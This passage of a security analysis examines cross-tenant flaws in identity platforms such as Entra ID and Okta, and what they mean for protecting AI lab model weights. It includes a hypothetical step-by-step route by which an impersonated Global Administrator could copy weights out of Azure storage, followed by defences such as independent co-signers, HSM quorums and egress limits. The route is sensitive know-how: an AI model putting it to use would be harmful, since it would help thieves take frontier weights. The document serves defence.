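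CVE records offer another way to count these flaws. Intruder's *CVE-2026-69836* (2026) shows that this CVE's record carries the tag `exclusively-hosted-service`, which marks software that only the provider runs. A researcher could collect every record with this tag and pick out the identity flaws, but the count would depend on each company's disclosure policy. It would omit Okta's long-username flaw, which has no CVE, and possibly the Connect Health flaw, which had none when Microsoft notified customers.

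How many of the eight cases count as cross-tenant impersonation depends on the definition. Four involve impersonation through a failure of the provider's own platform: actor tokens, Storm-0558, OneLogin and Google Workspace. Including nOAuth, where the outside application must also make a mistake, brings the total to five. Counting exposure of another tenant's data adds Entra Connect Health, for a total of six. Okta's flaw fits none of these definitions, and Microsoft has published too little about CVE-2026-69836 to classify it.

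### Rare and quickly fixed?

The table partly supports the view that these flaws are rare and that providers fix them quickly. Five repairs took 17 days or less, if Google's account is correct. After Mollema's report, Microsoft also searched its other services for similar mistakes, which is more useful than correcting only one API.

The slow repairs are hard to dismiss as exceptions, though. OneLogin took six months to fix its flaw, and Microsoft's exemption for older applications was still in place almost three years after nOAuth was disclosed. Even quick repairs give little indication of how many flaws remain.

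Even if eight cases in about three and a half years is few, the number of flaws present at any moment also depends on how long each one lasts. Suppose a platform acquired four serious flaws a year and each lasted 109 days, the average of the two exact figures above. On average, the platform would have 4 × 109 ÷ 365, or about 1.2, flaws at any moment. If each lasted 18 months, it would have six. The rate of four a year is hypothetical, but the calculation shows that a platform could rarely be free of flaws even if new ones were infrequent.

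### If outsiders find them, do well-funded attackers?

The opposing view is based on how few resources some of the discoverers had. Mollema tested a mismatched tenant while writing up another problem, and Catrambone used a free trial. A well-funded group could employ several people with their skills and would not have to stay within its own test tenants. SecurityWeek argues that the actor-token flaw could have done immense harm worldwide if a hostile state had discovered it.

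Access to a trial tenant does not make these attacks easy, however. Mollema had studied Entra ID since 2019, and the slides for *One Token to rule them all* show that he returned to actor tokens a year after discovering them. Catrambone built on another researcher's work. Many attackers also have easier methods, and Storm-0558 turned to phishing after it could no longer use forged tokens.

Two of the cases nevertheless show that attackers find such flaws. Storm-0558 discovered that a consumer key gave access to company mail, and Microsoft learned of this only after a customer reported the intrusion. The people who abused Google Workspace also found a mistake that Google had missed, although nothing suggests they were well funded.

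A similar case in November 2026 involved Azure API Management, which controls how applications connect to one another and is not an identity platform. *Azure API Management vulnerability exploited to steal customers' secrets* (Zorz, 2026) reports that attackers stole credentials stored there. *Norway says hackers exploited Microsoft security flaw to attack energy firms* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the energy company Equinor detected an attack on 17 November and that Norwegian authorities credited the country's energy sector with discovering the flaw. Microsoft dated its own discovery to 18 November, after attackers had exploited the flaw, and its fix to the next day. *Azure API Management Flaw Let Attackers Walk Off With Stored Secrets* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) notes that the fix did not cancel credentials that attackers had already taken.

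The evidence therefore favors assuming that capable attackers sometimes have a working flaw of this kind, but it doesn't show how often they do or that one is available for every platform. Storm-0558 is the only one of the eight cases publicly linked to a state, and it required a stolen key as well as a flaw.

Providers could help settle the question by publishing the flaws they find themselves. Suppose a provider found 20 identity flaws in a year and outsiders independently found 15. If ten appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. If only one appeared on both, it would be 300. The estimate would be rough, and probably too low because both groups tend to find the easier flaws. Outsiders do not have the providers' full lists, because Okta leaves some of its discoveries unpublished and Microsoft promises CVEs only for critical cloud flaws.

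## What an identity flaw could reach at an AI lab

OpenAI has publicly described using Entra ID, the platform where Mollema found the actor-token flaw, for logins to its research systems. An outsider who became Global Administrator at a lab that kept its model weights in Azure could probably copy them, unless the lab had safeguards that didn't depend on Entra ID. Audits and certifications offer limited reassurance, because they usually examine how a provider manages security rather than the code that validates its tokens.

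### What labs have published about their logins

According to OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), the company's research systems ran on Azure and used Entra ID as their "identity foundation". Entra ID assessed the risk of new sessions and flagged unusual logins, and OpenAI added its own detection tools.

OpenAI also built AccessManager, a service that controls which employees may use which resources. Access to storage containing weights required approval from several people and expired after a set period. Private links connected the storage to OpenAI's environment, which reduced the storage's exposure to the internet, and network rules blocked traffic to any outside address that OpenAI had not approved. But Azure still had to authenticate and authorize anyone opening the storage.

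This description dates from June 2024, and OpenAI expected its security features to change. An undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, describes an in-house team that builds the access systems protecting model weights across several clouds. OpenAI may therefore depend less on Entra ID than it did in 2024, or it may now use Entra ID to control access to other clouds too.

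OpenAI also accepts Entra ID tokens from customers' programs running in Azure. It validates the token, then issues an access token of its own. A forged Entra ID token might let an attacker use that customer's OpenAI account, but a separate system controls employees' access to model weights.

Google DeepMind is part of Google, which runs its own identity platform and can read and repair the code. Google therefore doesn't depend on an outside supplier, but it can still make mistakes, as the 2024 Workspace flaw showed. OpenAI's choice of provider doesn't show which one Anthropic or Meta uses. Labs also have a reason to keep this information private, because an attacker who knows which platform a lab uses knows where to look for flaws.

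### From administrator to weights: a hypothetical example

Suppose Ana works for an AI lab that keeps its weights in Azure storage and uses Entra ID for every login. An outsider has found a new flaw that lets them act as one of the lab's Global Administrators. They might then reach the weights as follows.

1. **Directory.** The intruder creates a new account, makes it a Global Administrator, and relaxes any Conditional Access rules that would block it. The intruder can now log in normally.
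2. **Subscription.** An Azure subscription holds a customer's servers, storage and other resources, and relies on one Entra ID tenant to identify its users. Azure lets Global Administrators give themselves control over permissions in all of the tenant's subscriptions, so that a company can recover one whose owner has left. The intruder uses this feature to become an owner of the subscription that holds the weights.
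3. **Storage.** Azure treats managing a storage account and reading its files as separate permissions, but an owner can assign both.
4. **Encryption keys.** Azure encrypts stored files and decrypts them for any caller with permission to read them. This protects against someone who steals a disk, but not against this intruder.
5. **Copying.** The intruder transfers the files to storage outside the lab's control.

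At each step, some safeguards depend on Entra ID or Azure permissions that the intruder now controls. The last column of the table lists the safeguards that would still work.

| Step | Safeguards the intruder could change or bypass | Safeguards that would still work |
|---|---|---|
| Directory | Conditional Access, multifactor authentication | None, because Entra ID controls the directory |
| Subscription | Limits on who can be an owner | None within that tenant |
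| Storage | Access roles, private links, approval by colleagues | None, if the lab manages them all through Azure |
| Encryption keys | Keys kept in Azure's own key service | Encryption before upload, with keys in separate hardware that the lab controls |
| Copying | Network rules set in Azure | A physical limit on how fast data can leave the storage |

Private links would offer limited protection. The storage would refuse connections from the internet, but anyone with owner rights on the subscription could change that setting or start a server inside the private network.

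Requiring several people to approve access has a similar weakness. Azure checks whether a caller has permission to read the files, not whether colleagues approved that permission, so an intruder who assigns the permission directly avoids the approval process. If the approvers also log in through Entra ID, someone who can impersonate any user could request access as Ana and approve the request as two of her colleagues.

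Encrypting the weights before upload would protect the stored copy. But the lab's servers have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder who owned the subscription could try to take over those servers. The experts RAND interviewed for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) strongly favored confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data while a program is using it, even from the server's administrator. RAND considered it feasible in the near term but not ready for production in mid-2024.

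The lab's programs may also depend on Entra ID. For programs running on Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers, Microsoft recommends using Entra ID identities instead of stored passwords to reach its Azure OpenAI service. This protects well against leaked passwords, but an intruder who controls the identity system may be able to pose as a program that is allowed to read the weights. This may be harder to notice than impersonation of an employee, whose colleagues might spot it.

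RAND estimated that a frontier model's weights took up terabytes. An intruder could copy two terabytes in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need more than 18 days over a connection physically limited to 10 megabits per second. The limit would have to apply to the storage, because an intruder might otherwise copy the files from one Azure account to another without using the lab's network. Customers cannot install bandwidth-limiting hardware in Microsoft's data centers, so this safeguard is practical mainly for weights on equipment the lab controls.

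Detection might still help. In 2024, OpenAI described software that enforces the expected configuration of its infrastructure, usually several times a day. If Ana's lab used similar software for permissions, it could remove an unexpected owner, but a half-hour copy might finish between checks. OpenAI also had detection measures it chose not to describe, which an intruder could not be sure of avoiding.

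### Weights in another cloud

Now suppose the lab keeps its weights in Amazon's cloud, but employees still log in there through Entra ID. Amazon's cloud has its own permissions and administrators, so a Global Administrator in Entra ID doesn't automatically control it. But it relies on Entra ID to identify employees, so the intruder could impersonate a researcher who has permission to read the weights, or add a new account to an Entra ID group that has access.

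The intruder's access would depend on what the lab allows through that login. If researchers can run programs that use the weights but cannot download the files, the intruder could not download them either. The lab might also have an emergency administrator account with a password and security key registered directly with Amazon. The intruder could not reach that account through Entra ID, and the lab could use it to cut off the Entra ID logins.

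### Laptops, email and research secrets

Some copies of the weights may be outside guarded storage. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker said labs sometimes still stored weights on researchers' hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected this to become less common. If Ana's lab managed its laptops through Microsoft's tools, a Global Administrator could install software on them.

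An intruder might also want to know how the lab trains its models. A later RAND report extends the security levels to these "algorithmic insights", which are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. At a lab that uses Microsoft 365, an intruder with Global Administrator rights could reach much of this material through email and shared files, even if the lab kept its weights on an isolated system.

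### What security standards recommend

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 ways to steal model weights. Four of them undermine the access control system itself, such as through a flaw in its code or access to secret material. RAND cites the example of the SolarWinds breach, in which intruders forged authentication tokens for Microsoft's cloud.

RAND expected that only a few capable states could break the basic encryption behind such systems, but noted that finding the weakest part of a modern login system might be easier. The actor-token and OneLogin flaws support this, because individual researchers found both without breaking any encryption. RAND also warned that an attacker who had developed such a capability could easily use it 10,000 times a year.

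The report defines five security levels by the kinds of attacker each should stop. The table gives its main recommendations on logins and suppliers. Each level includes the measures from the lower levels.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Recommendations on logins and suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Single sign-on, multifactor authentication and commercial identity tools |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | Hardware security keys for sensitive actions, and reviews of suppliers' security |
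| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, suppliers as secure as the lab, and two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Compliance with the US government's FedRAMP High standard, and four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, software written by the lab or an extremely reliable supplier, and eight independent layers |

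At level 1, RAND advises labs to rely on existing security products, because building their own is more likely to introduce flaws than to remove them. This is sensible advice for most organizations, but a lab that wants to stop state groups needs a supplier at least as secure as itself and can't inspect the supplier's code to check. From level 3 onward, RAND recommends giving elite outside testers access to design and code, but a lab can't give them code that its supplier hasn't shared.

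The requirement for independent layers is the most relevant to identity platforms. Suppose a lab has four safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing against a particular attack. If they are fully independent, all four fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if all four also accept the same identity provider's tokens, an attacker who can forge those tokens defeats them all. If there is a 1% chance that the attacker can do so, the attack succeeds about once in 100 attempts.

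In 2024 RAND observed that labs' voluntary safety frameworks often defined security by the attackers it should stop, but lacked concrete plans for achieving it. A lab that makes such a commitment should not trust its cloud provider by default. If it promises to stop criminal syndicates, it breaks that promise when one gets in, whether through the lab's own software or its identity provider's. A framework that excludes attacks through cloud providers should therefore list that exception openly.

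A nonprofit task force is preparing a more detailed standard for level 5. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), proposes keeping weights in enclaves inside a network with no outside connections. Such a network could not use Entra ID's cloud service for logins, so the lab would need a separate identity system inside it. That would rule out the attack on Ana's lab, but the lab would be responsible for any flaws in the new system.

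The draft's section on authentication covers only AI chips, which have to prove their identity before they exchange data. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, and the task force plans to add others, so leaving out identity providers does not mean that the task force considers them safe. The draft requires connections between sites to pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The same reasoning would support having two unrelated identity systems approve access to weights.

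Thiergart and colleagues also want two people to authorize critical operations on weights. A lab could enforce this with an approval workflow or by splitting a cryptographic secret between the two people. Splitting the secret protects better against impersonation, because an intruder who can impersonate both people could complete a workflow that relies on their ordinary logins but would still lack their parts of the secret.

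The task force wants labs to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Until then, labs that keep using connected identity platforms need some other reason to believe that the provider's software is sound.

### What outside audits examine

Many cloud providers give customers a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm's opinion on the provider's security controls. The more thorough type also covers whether the controls worked over several months. An auditor might check a sample of software changes to confirm that a second engineer approved each one, but does not usually repeat that engineer's review. If both engineers had overlooked a missing tenant check, the change could still pass the audit.

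FedRAMP, the program that authorizes cloud services for US federal agencies, goes further. It draws on NIST's catalog of security controls, and independent assessors examine the provider's evidence and test the running service. Under one control in the catalog, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, developers test their software, possibly by manual code review, and correct the flaws they find. However, the developers do this testing themselves, and the control does not prescribe particular tests, such as the one Mollema used to find the actor-token flaw.

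An assessor could run such a test without reading the source code, but might not think of it. Storm-0558 read the State Department's email in 2023 even though US policy generally requires federal agencies to use authorized cloud services.

A lab could also seek a contractual right to inspect the provider's code. Standard cloud contracts usually offer audit reports instead, and a provider with thousands of customers has good reasons to refuse, including the risk that its code will leak. An AI lab that spends heavily on cloud services might be able to negotiate more. It could ask for the kind of assessment described in NIST's catalog, in which the buyer or an independent expert analyzes a product or update before the buyer accepts it.

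Thiergart and colleagues apply this idea to AI chips and propose that labs test a sample of the chips before accepting them. A cloud service is harder to assess because the provider keeps changing it. A customer who inspected Okta's live code the day before the release that introduced the long-username flaw would not have found the flaw. A useful right of inspection would have to cover later releases too, and few customers could afford the staff to review each one.

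In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls for frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that these controls should monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor check whether the controls work, and both report to an independent committee of each company's board.

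In December the companies agreed that each would hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

These audits could improve labs' safety practices, but the controls that Mascellino describes mainly concern what models can do. An auditor could also ask who can copy the weights, since a thief could run a stolen model without the lab's controls. The auditor might then examine how Ana's lab depends on Entra ID, but not Entra ID's code, which belongs to Microsoft. Microsoft is not one of the six signatories, so the accord gives OpenAI's auditor no way to examine that code. Google signed the accord and owns its identity platform, so it could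 let its auditor inspect the token-validation code, although the commitments do not require this.

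## What a lab can do without access to the provider's code

A lab that cannot read its identity provider's code can still test the running service, add its own checks and limit how much an impersonator could take. Some of these measures make a flaw more likely to be noticed, while others protect the lab even after a flaw has let someone in. A measure is of the second kind if it would still work when the identity provider has authenticated an impersonator as a legitimate user.

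### Testing from outside

Outsiders found the actor-token, OneLogin and nOAuth flaws without seeing the providers' server code, working mainly in their own or trial tenants. A lab's security team can do the same. Microsoft encourages testers to open trial tenants and check whether one can access another. It applies the same rules to researchers, customers and the consultants customers hire.

Microsoft requires testers to stop once they have an initial proof that a flaw works. It forbids them to access other customers' data or use other people's credentials, including leaked ones, and bans automated tests that generate excessive traffic. Mollema's first cross-tenant request, made between test tenants, fits these rules, but measuring how fast an attack could spread through real guest accounts would not. Catrambone tested OneLogin, not Microsoft, but using another customer's directory token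 would have broken Microsoft's rules. These limits protect customers, but they often mean that only the provider can establish how far a flaw reached.

Microsoft's identity bounty program offers $100,000 for a complete report of a critical flaw that bypasses both authentication and multifactor authentication, and $10,000 for an incomplete one. It pays nothing for flaws Microsoft rates as moderate, the rating Microsoft gave Woodruff's 2025 report on nOAuth.

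The bounty program covers a list of named addresses. On 18 July 2025, the day after the first actor-token fix, Microsoft added an address that appears to belong to the Access Control Service, which issued those tokens. The address of Azure AD Graph, which accepted them from the wrong tenant, is still not on the list. A critical flaw in Azure AD Graph could still earn an award. ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reports that Microsoft now pays for any critical flaw affecting its online services, even in other companies' code.

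A lab could repeat its tests regularly to cover its provider's later releases too. Suppose its team knows of 20 interfaces and ten kinds of token. Trying each token on each interface with the wrong tenant, the wrong audience and the wrong user takes 600 requests, or ten minutes at one per second. These tests could reveal a missing check on any of the listed interfaces, but not on one the team doesn't know about. They would probably also have missed Okta's flaw, which appeared only with long usernames and usually during an outage, and no customer could have tested for the Storm-0558 flaw without a stolen key.

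Tests are more conclusive for settings that the lab controls. *Identity Broker case study* (Trojanowska-Korepta, 2025) describes a security test of a business application that used Okta to connect to its customers' own identity providers. The application's operator had set Okta to link incoming logins to existing accounts automatically, without restricting each provider to its own company's users. An administrator at one customer could therefore give a user the email address of someone at another customer and log in as that person. The same settings also gave access to an Okta administrator's account.

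An AI lab that lets business customers log in through their own providers could make this mistake too. It could use two test customers to find the problem and fix it the same day by having Okta accept only addresses at the right domain from each provider. Requiring multifactor authentication in Okta would help less than it seems, because a default Okta setup lets users log in for the first time before they have registered a second factor.

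### A second check that the provider cannot forge

A lab needs a check that doesn't rely on the identity provider, because testing offers no protection once the provider has authenticated an intruder as someone else. For example, if Ana wants to copy a set of weights, the system that holds them could require her to sign the request by touching a hardware security key, and a colleague, Ben, to approve it with his. If that system stores both public keys itself, an intruder who can impersonate Ana and Ben in Entra ID still cannot produce either signature.

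Cloudflare, an internet security company, sells a version of this check for individual users as part of Cloudflare Access, a service that controls who can reach a company's applications. Cloudflare's *Independent MFA for Access applications* (2026) announced in April that Access could require its own second factor after a user logs in through Entra ID, Okta or another provider. The company's *Mind the gap* (2026) promotes this as a "secondary root of trust" that would stop an attacker even if the login at the identity provider were false.

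That is true only if the lab configures it carefully. Cloudflare's *Independent MFA*, the product's documentation, shows three ways in which the second check can come to depend on the first:

- **Registration.** Users register their first key after logging in through the identity provider or with a one-time PIN. An intruder who impersonates an employee with no key yet could register one. Once an employee has a key, adding or removing another requires the existing one.
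- **Accepting the provider's word.** To spare users a second prompt, an optional setting lets Access skip its own check if the provider's token states that the user has already used a second factor. A forged token could state this too.
- **Replacement.** Administrators can delete a key when an employee loses it, and the employee then registers a new one. If the administrators log in to Cloudflare through Entra ID, an intruder could impersonate one of them, delete Ana's key and register another in her name.

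A lab can close these gaps by registering keys in person, leaving the optional setting off, and giving the administrators of its Cloudflare account a separate login. An intruder would then need to defeat two unrelated companies' systems. Lost keys would take longer to replace, and the lab still couldn't read Cloudflare's code.

The check must also cover every route to the weights. If Azure storage still accepts Entra ID tokens directly, an intruder can bypass Cloudflare. Approval by a colleague can also fail, since Ben may approve a plausible request from someone posing as Ana, and most hardware keys have no screen to show him what he is signing. He should confirm the request with her in person or by telephone, because an intruder who controls her Microsoft 365 account can also answer her messages.

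### How OpenPubkey's co-signer works

Access checks the second factor separately from the provider's token. OpenPubkey, an open-source project, can instead combine both results in one signed statement that any system can verify. It works with existing providers, including Google, Microsoft and Okta, without requiring them to change anything.

The design uses the nonce, a random value that an application can send to the identity provider during a login. The provider copies the nonce into the ID token it signs. OpenPubkey replaces the usual random value with a hash that also depends on the user's public key:

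```
nonce = SHA3-256(Ana's public key, algorithm, random value)
```

This looks like any other nonce to the provider. The login steps below include the optional co-signer, a service that checks a second factor. The steps involving the co-signer come from the commented code in OpenPubkey's *cos.go* (2024).

1. A program on Ana's computer creates a new key pair and sends the nonce to the identity provider.
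2. Ana logs in as usual. The provider returns an ID token that contains her identity and the nonce.
3. The program attaches the public key and the random value, so that anyone can recompute the hash, and signs the result with Ana's new private key. OpenPubkey calls this a PK token.
4. The program opens the co-signer's page in Ana's browser and passes it the PK token with a signed request.
5. The co-signer checks Ana's second factor and returns a short code to the program.
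6. The program signs the code with the same private key and sends it back. This shows that whoever completed the check also holds the key in the PK token.
7. The co-signer signs the PK token, and the program adds this signature.

A server that holds weights can then require signatures from both the provider and the co-signer before it accepts a request signed with Ana's key. An attacker with the provider's signing key could create an ID token that links Ana's name to the attacker's public key, but the co-signer would ask for Ana's second factor. A dishonest co-signer could approve a false key but could not produce the provider's signature. *OpenPubkey (Augmenting OpenID Connect with User held Signing Keys)* (Heilman, 2023) therefore argues that the system stays secure unless both parties are compromised. Heilman helped create OpenPubkey, but the argument follows from the design if the co-signer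 registers users' second factors without relying on the identity provider.

The protection is lost if the server does not require the co-signer's signature. Docker's *How to Use OpenPubkey to Solve Key Management via SSO* explains that the co-signer is optional and that, without it, users still have to trust the identity provider. According to the Go package documentation on pkg.go.dev, a verifier set up for a co-signer requires the co-signer's signature by default.

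Each protected system also needs software that verifies PK tokens. Sigstore, a software-signing project, objects that this verifier must keep up with providers' changing keys, which adds complexity and more places to attack. If the co-signer is offline, nobody can log in. The co-signer also learns who logs in and when, so users have to trust it with that information.

*OIDC^2* (2023), which proposes a competing design, criticizes OpenPubkey for making users judge which applications they can trust to request these tokens. An application that handles Ana's login could insert its own public key instead of hers. The objection is serious for the general public, who would have to recognize trustworthy applications by an identifier. It matters less inside a lab, where an administrator could approve one login program and set every server to reject others.

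OpenPubkey's larger limitation is that it protects only systems that require it. Azure AD Graph and Exchange Online accepted Microsoft's tokens without a second signature, so a co-signer would not have kept Mollema out of the directory or Storm-0558 out of the State Department's email. A co-signer could protect model weights on servers that the lab runs itself.

### Logins that several servers must approve

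A provider could also make its customers less dependent on any single server. In threshold single sign-on, several identity servers check each user, and an application accepts the login only if enough of them agree. Miao's *PASTA* describes a password-based version in which any *t* of *n* servers can together issue a token, but *t* − 1 cannot forge one.

*On the design of Survivable Distributed Passwordless Authentication and Single Sign-On* (Ferretti, Magnanini and colleagues) extends the idea to ordinary hardware security keys. When Ana logs in, each server sends her browser a different random challenge. The browser combines the challenges into one value, and Ana touches her key once to sign it. Each server checks that its own challenge is part of the signed value, then issues a signed statement naming Ana. To tolerate one compromised server, the paper's sample design needs three or four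 servers. At least three must take part in each login, and at least two must name the same user.

The older password-based systems show how hard it is to make such a service reliable. According to Ferretti and colleagues, PASTA has no procedure for restoring a compromised server. Another system, PESTO, has one, but nobody can log in if even one server is unavailable. Their own design can handle both problems, but they left measuring its speed to later work.

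Threshold sign-on would have made a theft like Storm-0558's less useful, because one stolen key could not have produced enough statements. It might not have prevented the actor-token flaw. The design assumes that the servers fail independently, but one provider runs them all, and if they share faulty code, they will all approve the same false login. The provider would need to run separately written software on some servers, which would be expensive, and customers would have to take its word that it had. A lab cannot itself add this protection to Entra ID or Okta.

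### Limiting what an intruder can take

Other safeguards assume that the intruder has already logged in as an administrator. They work only if that access doesn't give the intruder control over them.

A lab can keep its decryption keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that stores keys and uses them without releasing them. Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview* describes a version that reserves part of the hardware for one customer. According to the overview, the customer's administrators approve changes with private keys they create outside Google's cloud, for example on a YubiKey, and can withdraw Google's permission to use the stored keys at any time. A lab that suspected an intrusion could use this as an emergency stop, though it would also stop any of the lab's own programs that needed those keys.

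Google Cloud's *Cloud HSM architecture* specifies that at least two people must approve each change to the customer's part of the hardware. The rule doesn't cover each use of a key, which depends on Google's ordinary permissions. An intruder posing as a program with permission to decrypt weights might therefore be able to decrypt them without anyone's approval.

Amazon's equivalent can go further. AWS's *The quorum category in CloudHSM CLI* explains that customers can require several approvals for operations with a particular key, such as signing. According to AWS's instructions, approvers register their public keys with the hardware itself, so an Entra ID administrator cannot simply add another approver. A lab would need to confirm that the rule covers the operation that decrypts its weights. It could not wait for approvals every time a server loaded a model, so this protection best suits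 archived copies and bulk exports.

A lab can limit how fast data leaves its network, and the limit is most useful if it is based on how quickly the lab can respond to an intruder. Suppose the model weights take up two terabytes and the security team needs a day to notice an intruder and cut off the connection. To lose no more than 5% of the weights in that time, the lab would have to limit transfers to about 9 megabits per second. Legitimate transfers to another data center would need a separate route or a temporary exception. The people who can grant exceptions should not log in to the limiting device through Entra ID, because an intruder who impersonated them there could raise the limit.

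A lab can set up alerts for administrative changes in Entra ID. It can send a copy of its audit log to a system where Entra ID administrators have no rights and nobody can alter old entries. An intruder with Global Administrator rights could stop the copying, so the system should raise an alarm if entries stop arriving. The alerts should cover changes to applications as well as new administrators. *One Token to rule them all* notes that attackers often add a credential to an existing application and give it permission to read email or files. Microsoft's testing rules encourage customers to test their own monitoring, so a lab could make such changes deliberately and measure how long its staff take to respond.

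The table applies these measures to the earlier cases. For the actor-token, OneLogin and Okta flaws, it assumes the intruder wanted stored files such as model weights.

| Case | Second key checked by the system holding the data | Separate approval for decryption | Limit on outgoing data | Alerts kept elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entra ID actor tokens | Yes, if no other route led to the files | Yes | Yes, by slowing the copying | For changes, but not directory reads |
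| Storm-0558 | No, Exchange Online did not ask for one | No, Exchange Online could read the mail | No, the mail was on Microsoft's servers | No, reading mail changed no settings |
| OneLogin connector | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, by blocking the misdirected logs too | Only if the intruder changed settings |
| Google Workspace and nOAuth | Only if the outside application required it | No, the application could read the data | No | No |
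| Okta long usernames | Yes | Yes | Yes, by slowing the copying | Only if the intruder changed settings |

These measures protect stored weights much better than they protect email or data in outside applications. Employees need to open their email and application data all day, and the lab doesn't control the systems that hold it.

### Identity software the lab can read

A lab could replace its provider with identity software that it runs itself. It could then read the code, test new versions before installing them and repair flaws without waiting for the provider. It could also keep the login server off the public internet and give it only one tenant, so an attacker could not start from another customer's tenant. But running the software itself would not add a second check, so if every application still relied on that one server, a mistake there could let the wrong person into all of them.

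Published code has contained some of the same mistakes as closed code. ZITADEL, an open-source identity platform, can accept a login based on a token from another provider. OSV's *CVE-2026-55669* (2026) reports that ZITADEL checked the token's signature and issuer but not its audience, so it could accept a token made for another application. The flaw scored 4.2 out of 10, a medium rating, partly because the attack was complex. ZITADEL fixed it in versions 3.4.12 and 4.15.2. The audience check is a basic part of token validation, but making the code public had not ensured that someone would notice its absence sooner.

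WSO2's open-source identity software had a flaw in how it separated tenants. When a user allowed an application in one tenant to access their data, the software could apply that consent to applications with the same name in other tenants. WSO2 (2026) rates the flaw, CVE-2025-13475, as low severity (3.5) and notes that it doesn't affect installations without multiple tenants, so a lab that ran the software only for itself would have been safe from it.

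A third mistake was in the login component of Supabase, a platform that developers use to build applications. An operator could restrict Microsoft logins to a single Entra ID tenant, but a faulty condition always removed the restriction:

```
if !IsAzureIssuer(x) || !IsAzureCIAMIssuer(x)
```

The condition checks whether an issuer's address is not of one Microsoft type *or* not of another. No address can be both types at once, so the condition is always true. The developer should have used "and". As a result, the component did not reject a token from another tenant at this point and went on to check it against keys that Microsoft's tenants share. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-XJKJSANG* rates the flaw as low severity. Anthropic found it by analyzing the code and did not run an attack to confirm the effect.

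All three flaws were rated far less severe than the actor-token flaw, which scored 10.0, but three examples are too few to show that self-run software generally has milder flaws. A low score may also understate the danger to a particular lab, because a missing audience or tenant check matters more if the software protects model weights.

The main argument for using a large provider is that it can repair a flaw for all its customers itself. Microsoft fixed the actor-token flaw for every customer in three days, before most of them knew it existed. With self-run software, each operator has to learn of the flaw and install the update, while attackers can compare the old and new code to see what changed. WSO2's paying customers also had to create two database tables after updating, and WSO2 told users without a subscription to move to a newer, unaffected version.

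A lab that runs its own identity software and has engineers on call could install an update within hours, even if other operators are slower. It would still need people who understood the code well enough to make use of it. Their mistakes could lock out the whole company or let in an intruder whom a large provider's security team might have caught. A large provider remains the better choice for most logins. Self-run software is more useful as a small, separate system that approves access to model weights, because an intruder would then have to get past both it and the provider.

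### AI models as code reviewers

An AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found the Supabase flaw. This is direct evidence that a model can detect a missing tenant comparison by reading code. Azure AD Graph also lacked a tenant comparison. Anthropic's security team reviewed the finding and sent it to Supabase's maintainers on 15 May 2026. They released a patch 18 days later, and Anthropic published the details in August.

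AI models therefore give labs more reason to use software they can inspect. A small security team could have a model review the whole login system and every later update, which few customers could afford to do with human reviewers. Attackers can examine the same public code, though, so a lab that runs such software has to keep reviewing it and installing fixes.

For closed software, the provider has to do the review. Neither the Supabase report nor Microsoft's advisory on CVE-2026-69836 shows whether providers run models on their own token-validation code.

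An AI lab can ask its provider directly about flaws in the provider's code, and offer its model to help find them. The provider could run the model inside its own network, so the code would never leave, and report to the lab how many flaws the model found, how serious they were and how long they had existed. It could also run the model on every change before release, which might have caught Okta's long-username flaw.

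A clean result would not prove the code was safe. The Supabase mistake was visible in a single line, but many of the identity flaws arose from how components interacted. A model that read only Microsoft's signature library, for example, might have missed the flaw that Storm-0558 exploited. To find such a flaw, a model would need the provider to supply all the programs involved and the rules that connect them, including old interfaces that the provider's engineers may have forgotten.

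Without the provider's help, a lab can still use models on the software it can examine. Catrambone found OneLogin's connector easy to decompile, and a model could help a lab study similar programs on its own servers if the license permits. A model could also search the lab's own applications for code that identifies users by email address. Before reporting a suspected flaw in Microsoft's services, the lab should confirm it with a test in its own tenants, because Microsoft's identity bounty program excludes reports from automated tools.
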